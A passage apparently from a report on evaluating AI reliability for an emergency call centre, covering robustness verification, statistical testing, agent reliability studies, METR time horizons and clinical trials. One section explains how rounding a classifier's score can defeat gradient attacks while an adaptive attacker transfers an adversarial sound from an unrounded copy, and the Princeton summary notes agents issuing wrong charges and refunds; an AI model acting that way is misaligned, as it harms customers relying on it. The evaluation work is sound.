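That share depends on how good the search is. In the 2026 competition, three programs looked for counterexamples in the 45 traffic-sign cases and found 36, 22 and 1. Anyone using only the last program would have concluded that the networks were almost perfectly robust. The organisers also included 60 cases from a set whose designers had hidden some counterexamples from projected gradient descent. The winner found 45 there, and the program in third place overall found 7.

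The same weakness in a test can let a defence pass, sometimes without the developer intending it. If the supplier rounds the classifier's score to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the recording usually leaves the score the same, so an attack that follows the slope of the score has no slope to follow and fails. The classifier passes the test, though it is as easy to fool as before. An adaptive attacker who knows about the rounding can search for a sound that fools a copy of the classifier without rounding, then play that sound to the real system.

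Stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that had seemed to work. Cohen and colleagues list several such studies and conclude that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. ISO/IEC likewise say in the 2021 overview that known remedies for adversarial examples work only to a certain degree.

The draft 24029-3 names some attack methods but doesn't ask for attacks adapted to the system's defences, which I think is its most serious gap. A supplier could run the oldest and weakest of the named attacks and report an excellent figure. The centre should ask that testers know how the defences work and record what they tried.

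### Reworded sentences, reordered answers and foreign road signs

The competition's language task tests whether a network still classifies sentences correctly when they are reworded. Its designers took questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. They made variations of each sentence by changing letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Other software turned each version into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all versions of a sentence. A verifier then had to prove that a small network put every point in the box into the right class.

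The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes (39%) and found a counterexample in each of the other 662, even though the developers had trained the networks to withstand changes within such boxes. The result probably overstates the problem for real users, because a box also contains points between the sentences, and a counterexample may not correspond to anything a person could write. However, a proof covers a new rewording only if the numbers representing that rewording fall inside the box.

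For large language models, testers usually have to rely on sampling. If the supplier compares models on multiple-choice questions, it should change the order of the answers as well as the wording. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in any order and picks option A on the rest. If A is right for 40% of the rest, the model scores 76%. If the supplier shuffles the options so that each of four positions is right equally often, the same model scores 70%. The six-point difference comes from the order of the answers.

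Traffic signs offer an example of shifted data. The networks in the competition date from 2023, and their developers trained them on German signs. The developers then tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, keeping only the types of sign that also exist in the German set:

| Network input | German signs correct | Belgian signs correct | Chinese signs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
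| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The network that did better on German signs did worse on Chinese signs, so a buyer who chose by the German score would have picked the wrong one for China. How far the scores fell is less certain, because the German figures cover 43 types of sign, the Belgian ones 23 and the Chinese ones 15, and the shared types may be easier or harder than the rest. The developers could have separated the effect of the country from that of the mix of sign types by rescoring the networks on only the German signs of the shared types.

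A proof can cover some shifts. In another competition task, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to show that a classifier classifies all of them correctly. Six programs settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Slanting a digit is closer to a real change of conditions than slightly changing each pixel. But the proof covers only the versions that the generative network can produce. A similar proof for Austrian German would need a network that produces every way an Austrian might make the call, which would be hard to check.

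### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

NIST's framework notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, and there is decent evidence of this for worst-case changes. In the 2019 experiments by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more smoothing noise gave larger certified radii but fewer correct answers on ordinary images:

| Noise σ | Correct on ordinary images | Certified radius | Correct with that guarantee |
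|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Ladner and colleagues report a similar pattern for networks trained to provide robustness guarantees. On small images in ten classes, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57% for a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255.

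One explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is that the most informative clues are sometimes the most fragile. Suppose a classifier of phone calls can rely on one of two clues. A faint sound on the line identifies 97% of calls correctly, but a slight disturbance reverses it, so a classifier that relies on it is right about only 3% of disturbed calls. The caller's words identify 90% of calls correctly, with or without the disturbance. If these are the only clues to choose from, the supplier can't have both 97% accuracy and robustness.

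The conflict isn't inevitable, though. If every recording of an arrest differs from every recording without one by more than twice the size of the disturbance, a classifier could in principle label all of them correctly, disturbed or not, by picking the class of the nearest undisturbed recording. With such a gap, any loss of accuracy comes from the training method or from too little data, and better methods could remove it.

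In some cases, both measures improved together. On a harder set of images in the 2026 report, widening the network slightly raised the share correct, from 41.2% to 41.9%, and the share correct with a guarantee, from 27.8% to 28.4%.

Another comparison in that report may not show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. On the ten-class images, the wider network got more ordinary images right (85.4% compared with 83.5%), but the verifier guaranteed fewer of its answers against changes of up to 2/255 (60.3% compared with 66.0%). However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's cases and 6.6% of the narrower one's. The share that withstands the changes is therefore between 60% and 75% for the wider network and between 66% and 73% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

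On balance, current methods for withstanding worst-case changes seem to reduce accuracy, and the loss grows with the size of the change. These results all come from images, so they are weak evidence about emergency calls with motorway noise. The supplier would have to measure the effect on those calls itself.

Suppose the centre retrains the classifier with noisy recordings. Recall on quiet calls falls from 85% to 84%, and recall on noisy calls rises from 78% to 82%. Noise now lowers recall by 2 points instead of 7, which is well within the agreed limit if a larger test confirms it. But if only one arrest call in ten is noisy, overall recall falls from 84.3% to 83.8%. The retrained classifier finds more arrests than the original only if more than a fifth of arrest calls are noisy, so the centre needs to know that share before it asks for a more robust system.

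## Measuring reliability over repeated use

Recall and robustness figures describe how the classifier performs on a set of recordings. The dispatch centre will run the classifier on every call for years, so the centre also needs to know how often it will fail and how long it is likely to run between failures. Both depend on what counts as a failure. Suppose the centre and the supplier agree to count a call as a failure here if the software produces no score for it. Missed arrests are assessed against a separate threshold, because everyone expects some.

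### Failure rates and survival

If software fails on a share p of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 99% for 100 calls and 37% for 10,000, so a buyer who makes 10,000 calls will probably see at least one failure.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers use an hourly failure rate, λ, and the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). A server that averages 1,000 hours between failures has a 98.8% chance of lasting a 12-hour shift and a 49% chance of lasting a 30-day month. The formula assumes a constant rate, but disks fail more often as they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but its failure rate can change with its inputs.

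A conventional program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. If a program that handles phone calls crashes on every call with 30 seconds of silence and on no others, its failure rate is the share of calls with that silence. The rate therefore depends on the callers as well as the program. Stating a failure rate for such software requires a usage profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs.

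Suppose the software never fails on mobile calls from indoors, fails on 1 in 10,000 mobile calls from outdoors, and fails on 1 in 500 calls made over the internet. If these three types make up 70%, 25% and 5% of calls, it fails on 1.25 of every 10,000 calls. If internet calls grow to 15% and indoor mobile calls shrink to 60%, it fails on 3.25 of every 10,000, even though the code is the same.

A random sample of the centre's traffic follows the usage profile automatically. Testers looking for bugs often test many rare and awkward calls instead, which helps them find faults but gives a failure rate that is far too high. They can correct for this by calculating the failure rate for each kind of call and weighting it by that kind's share of the usage profile.

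Real calls also aren't fully independent. A storm can bring 200 calls with the same crackle on the line within an hour, and software that fails on the crackle will fail on all of them. The yearly average may look fine even though the failures are concentrated on the night when the centre is busiest.

### The rule of three

Suppose the software handles n calls in a test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

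(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 calls, a tester needs about 30,000 calls without a failure. A centre that takes 300 calls a day would need 100 days.

If one call fails, the tester needs about 47,000 calls in total to support the same claim. If two fail, the tester needs about 63,000. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to extend the test after a failure, for the same reason that a supplier shouldn't keep adding calls to a failed recall test.

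The failure-free test often rejects software that meets the requirement. A system that fails on 1 in 20,000 calls is twice as good as the requirement, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 calls without a failure. One that fails on 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A supplier that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs software much better than the requirement, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

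Replaying recordings saves time, but only new recordings count as new trials. If a tester plays 300 calls 100 times each to a program that always handles the same call the same way, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 trials. If the software fails on call 20,000 and the supplier fixes the bug, the count should start again with new calls. The new version will handle the old recordings well because the supplier had them while fixing the bug, but it may contain a new one.

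### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

A centre can manage thirty thousand calls, though doing so is a nuisance. But halving the claimed failure rate doubles the testing required, and for the most demanding uses the testing becomes impossible. Aviation engineers often aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would still take 34 years.

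Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered getting around the problem by having several teams write the same program separately and deciding the output by vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But independence has to be shown, and testing for it means observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

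Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next t hours will also be free of failures is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is 50% when t equals t₀, so however long the system has run without failing, it has only an even chance of running as long again.

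After 30,000 successful calls, the centre can be 99% confident that the next day's 300 calls will all succeed, but only 50% confident that the next 30,000 will. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief in the system's reliability, and the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief.

A simple design, a mathematical proof or a long record with similar products can give other grounds for confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that none of these, as they then stood, could justify a figure like one failure in a billion hours. They did not claim that ultra-reliable software can't exist. Defenders of existing practice can answer that airliners have flown with critical software for decades and that it has very rarely caused a crash. This record is good evidence about those aircraft, but it became available only after someone had decided to let them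 fly. Such a record also supports less confidence in a neural network, because engineers usually can't inspect its logic or prove much about it, and a retrained version is a different program.

### Miles driven

Self-driving cars are a test case because the death rate with human drivers is known and very low. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The report calculates that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

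Injuries are much more common, so they take far less driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock put the equivalent distance for injuries at 3.9 million miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven enough to settle part of the question. Its published data covered 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, and showed about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the company expected of human drivers in the same areas. That is ample mileage to establish a difference this large. The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo chose, and the result applies only to the cities and roads where the cars operate.

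The same miles are too few to support much of a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate for human drivers, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, and there would still be a 25% chance of seeing none. Waymo's total had been 96 million miles three months earlier. At that pace it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

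Waymo also updated its software while accumulating those miles. Pooling the miles assumes that each new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is plausible for most updates but would be false for a bad one.

### At least one success, or success every time

Language models complicate measurement further because they can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can summarise repeated runs with two common measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. They are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

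Which measure matters depends on how the answers are used. If a model writes code and an automatic test can pick out a version that works, one success in eight tries may be enough. But every failure matters when a model summarises emergency calls, because the dispatcher reads whatever summary the model produces.

Suppose the summarising model gets 90% of runs right. If every call is equally hard, the chance that it summarises a given call correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it instead always succeeds on half of the calls and succeeds 80% of the time on the others, the average is still 90%, but the chance of eight correct summaries rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸, or 58%. In the extreme case, where it always succeeds on nine calls out of ten and never on the tenth, the chance is 90%.

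A single-run average doesn't show whether failures are confined to certain inputs or come and go. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, as with the 22 models that NIST analysed.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the success rate to the power k instead gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

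### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google used these measures to test how often leading models get easy questions wrong. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants, which differ in names, wording or layout. The tasks include counting the mugs without steam in a picture, following an arrow, and reordering a string of letters.

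Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
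| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on single tries and average 86% when all 16 answers have to be right. Small differences between models on single tries become large on this stricter score. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

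These scores are still much higher than they would be if errors were spread evenly over all questions. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its actual rate is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on the same few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and half to questions it sometimes got right.

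Failing one question only weakly predicted that a model would fail other variants in the same family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had exactly one question that models failed, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. This looks more like sensitivity to some detail of the question than a missing skill. Robustness tests that make small changes to questions are meant to find such sensitivity.

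About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. More reasoning time helped the models a great deal with symbols and text but very little with pictures. When reasoning effort was raised from low to high, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

The exam includes only questions that at least one model on a trial panel had already got wrong. Its usage profile therefore matches no real user's, and the percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which limits the bias against any particular model, but the questions still test known weak spots.

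The 86% also has no human equivalent, because nobody tested whether one person could answer 16 questions without a mistake. Four people tried the original question in each family, and the team kept only the families where at least three of them solved it. Even on those questions, their answers were right 91% of the time, which is lower than the top models' single-try scores. The exam shows that the best models are not perfectly consistent on easy tasks, but it doesn't show that people would do better.

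### The Princeton study of agents

An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a database, can be unreliable in more ways than a model that only answers questions. It may take different steps each time to reach the right result, cost an unpredictable amount to run, or do damage when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to define twelve metrics in four groups. They applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

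| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, actions, order of actions and costs over repeated runs | Low for all models. Agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Success before and after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats. Rewording hurt some of them badly |
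| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence levels became more accurate, but were not always better at singling out failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how much harm that could do | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench whose answer keys had passed checking. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of each instruction, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where the providers allowed it, but results still varied between runs, partly because of rounding in the hardware and changing loads on the servers.

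Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to do a task. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would otherwise get an excellent score.

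In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers draw on an earlier round of this work, with 14 models, and ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of evaluations. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want evaluators to publish full transcripts, because the final score may not show that an agent issued a wrong refund halfway through a conversation. They ask evaluators to say whether a claim assumes that a person checks the agent's work, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

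The study is more limited than its title suggests. It used only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 tasks, and tested only one kind of supporting software on each. A language model judged the safety violations. All 15 models tested are older than today's leading models.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, builds a success rate into its measure of capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's staff first estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred software tasks. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve for its chance of success against the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Task length is the human expert's time, used as a measure of difficulty,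 and the agent usually finishes much faster.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is presumably the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time, METR's usual headline figure.

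The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. METR corrected an error in its calculations on 3 March, and two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the number literally because the test included few long tasks.

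Under the survival formula, an agent that failed at a constant rate per hour of work would have an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), or 4.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measured figure was about one hour, probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's example, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% success rate mostly reflected a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

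The curve is unreliable at the success rates that a dispatch centre would want. Extrapolating from the two February figures gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds, but that reflects the curve's shape more than the model's ability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99% at any length.

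Other researchers have examined how solid the horizons are:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
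- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

Naam extrapolated these estimates from a general index of capability rather than taking them from METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Their direction is less surprising, because METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

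### Whether reliability lags behind capability

The Princeton results suggest that it does. METR's work suggests the opposite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Long tasks have many steps, and an agent that can't avoid or repair errors won't finish them.

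Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so an agent learning a task loses consistency before regaining it. This is a reasonable way to separate consistency from skill, but a model can succeed more often on every task and still get a lower score. Measures such as pass^k, which count only successes, can't fall when the success rate on every task rises.

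By that kind of measure, newer models are more consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% on single tries and 49.7% on the strict score, while Fable 5.2 got 93.4% and 73.7%. Single-try failures fell by 54% and strict failures by 48%, so the two improved at a similar pace. Reliability can appear to be improving much faster if the gains are compared in percentage points (24 compared with 8), or to be lagging if only the levels are compared.

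METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. A commenter on the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* noticed that the two had recently begun to diverge. METR's horizons for GPT-4, from 2023, were about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%, a ratio of roughly 6. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was nearly 14. The increase could be noise, since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it would also fit the Princeton finding.

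Reliability seems to rise with capability on tasks that a model can already mostly do, and to stay poor on tasks at the limit of its ability. Users give a better model harder work, so they can see as many failures as before even if it has become more reliable on earlier tasks.

### Confidence and abstention

An imperfect model would be much easier to use if it signaled when it was likely to be wrong. The dispatcher could rely on the summary when the model's confidence was high and listen more closely when it was low. This requires two properties that are easily confused. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that the model gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

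Suppose the summarising model states whether the patient is breathing, and is right in 900 of 1,000 calls. If it gives 90% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the dispatcher can't use its confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose instead that it gives 97% confidence on 800 calls and gets 776 right, and gives 62% on the other 200 and gets 124 right. It is still perfectly calibrated. If the software now withholds every answer below 90% confidence, the error rate among the remaining answers falls from 10% to 3%.

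Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination by asking agents, after they had finished, how confident they were. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A buyer who asks only about calibration could easily get a model whose confidence is little help in telling its successes from its failures.

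Doubts expressed in words are no more reliable as a guide to errors. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the cases where they were wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for hedging, so it isn't clear whether the models hedge more when they are wrong or hedge a lot in general.

Another way to detect uncertainty is to run the model several times and withhold the answer if the runs disagree. This works when a model gets a question wrong on some runs but not others, so it is less useful for more consistent models. GPT-6 Luna got 75% of the exam's questions right on a single try but only 61% right on all four tries, so disagreement would expose many of its errors. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try and 97.5% right on all four. Nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time, and repeated runs would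 reveal those only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

Abstention also has drawbacks. In the example, the software withholds 200 of 1,000 answers, 124 of them correct, and the dispatcher probably needed help most on those 200 calls. Confidence estimates that were accurate on last year's calls may also be wrong on new kinds of call, when a warning would be most useful.

Abstention can therefore raise a model's accuracy from 90% on all calls to 97% on the calls it answers, which may be enough when a person is listening to the same call. The centre still needs evidence that the confident answers are reliable. If it wants fewer than 1 error in 10,000 among them, the rule of three applies to those answers alone. With the model confident on 80% of calls, someone would have to check about 37,500 calls and find no error in the 30,000 confident answers.

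## Testing the whole system with its users before release

The example classifier helps patients only if dispatchers act on its flags, and its recall on recordings doesn't show whether they will. So testers have to watch people use the whole system to validate it.

A model can even achieve high recall with flags that come too late to be useful. Recordings of emergency calls include the dispatcher's voice, so a model trained on whole calls could learn to associate instructions such as "put your hands on the middle of his chest" with cardiac arrest. It would then flag arrests very accurately, but only after the dispatcher had recognised them. Counting flags alone would not reveal this, so the test should also compare the time of each flag with the time when the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

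### From integration test to controlled trial

Testers can move from recordings to real use in four steps:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration test | Testers play recordings through the real line, server and display | Whether flags reach the screen, and how late | How the system copes with live traffic |
| Silent running | The system processes live calls but hides its flags | Recall, false alarms and outages on current calls | Whether dispatchers would act on the flags |
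| Supervised pilot | A few dispatchers see the flags while a supervisor listens | Confusion, workarounds and annoyance | Whether the flags improve results |
| Controlled trial | A random draw decides which calls show flags | Whether the flags change what dispatchers do | Rare harms, and the effect of later versions |

Silent running takes little effort for what it offers. If the centre takes 300 calls a day and 2% of them concern an arrest, 78 days yield about 470 arrests, the number the supplier needs for its larger recall test. Silent running also shows the most that flags could help, because they can only help with arrests that dispatchers miss or recognise late.

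A pilot is far too small to measure recall. Dispatchers who handle a fifth of the calls for 30 days will take about 36 cardiac arrest calls. That is enough to discover a problem such as the flag covering the address field, but not to detect a change in how many arrests they recognise. People also behave differently when a supervisor is listening.

Suppose dispatchers now recognise 70% of arrests and the centre hopes the flags will raise this to 75%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that gain needs about 1,250 arrests in each group, or almost 14 months of calls. Detecting a rise in survival from 10% to 11% would take the same centre more than 13 years, so it would have to join with other centres or measure only recognition.

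### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a system very like the example. From September 2018 to December 2019, software listened to calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. When it suspected an arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert. After exclusions, 654 confirmed arrests remained:

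| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The software itself, however, had higher recall than the dispatchers (85.0% compared with 77.5%) over all 1,110 arrests in the calls it processed. An earlier test on recordings had found a recall of 84.1%, close to the live result, but gave no indication of how dispatchers would respond to the alerts.

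Much of the explanation is that dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests on calls that the software flagged. Perfect use of the alerts could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10. The alerts may still help, since a 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 7 points.

Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts. About 82% of those they saw were false, and the software didn't explain any of them, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. In 22 calls, the alert was right but the dispatcher still didn't recognise the arrest.

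The main comparison leaves out two problems that would matter to a buyer. First, because of outages, the software processed only 75% of calls. The outages affected arrest calls and other calls equally, so the software flagged only about 64% of all arrests. Second, the trial randomized only calls that the software had flagged. If dispatchers had started to take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart was beating, they would have done worse on the arrests that the software missed, and the comparison would not have included those calls.

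There is still little evidence of this kind. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 peer-reviewed studies published since January 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and these showed no consistent improvement in dispatch outcomes. Eleven developed a model, but none tested it on independent data.

AI has improved results in other kinds of work. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists read each X-ray in standard screening, while in the other kind, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.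 The rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The contrast with Copenhagen is probably due in part to how the work was designed. In MASAI, the software's score determined what happened next, and radiologists had time to look at what it had marked. In Copenhagen, the dispatcher had to attend to a frightened caller as well as the alert, and was free to ignore the alert.

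### Sepsis warnings in American hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021. They measured an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the cut-off they examined, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospital stays.

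One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so the model could partly detect what doctors already suspected. A classifier that relies on the dispatcher's instructions has the same fault.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The hospitals switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

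Hospitals still can't copy each other's cut-offs. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. Precision at those cut-offs was between 13% and 26%. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, recall there falls from 60% to about 42%.

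Wong and colleagues also found that the typical true warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. That leaves time to act, but the study didn't examine whether anyone acted on the warnings or whether patients fared better.

### Medical advice for the public

Unlike dispatchers, members of the public may not know which questions to ask. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

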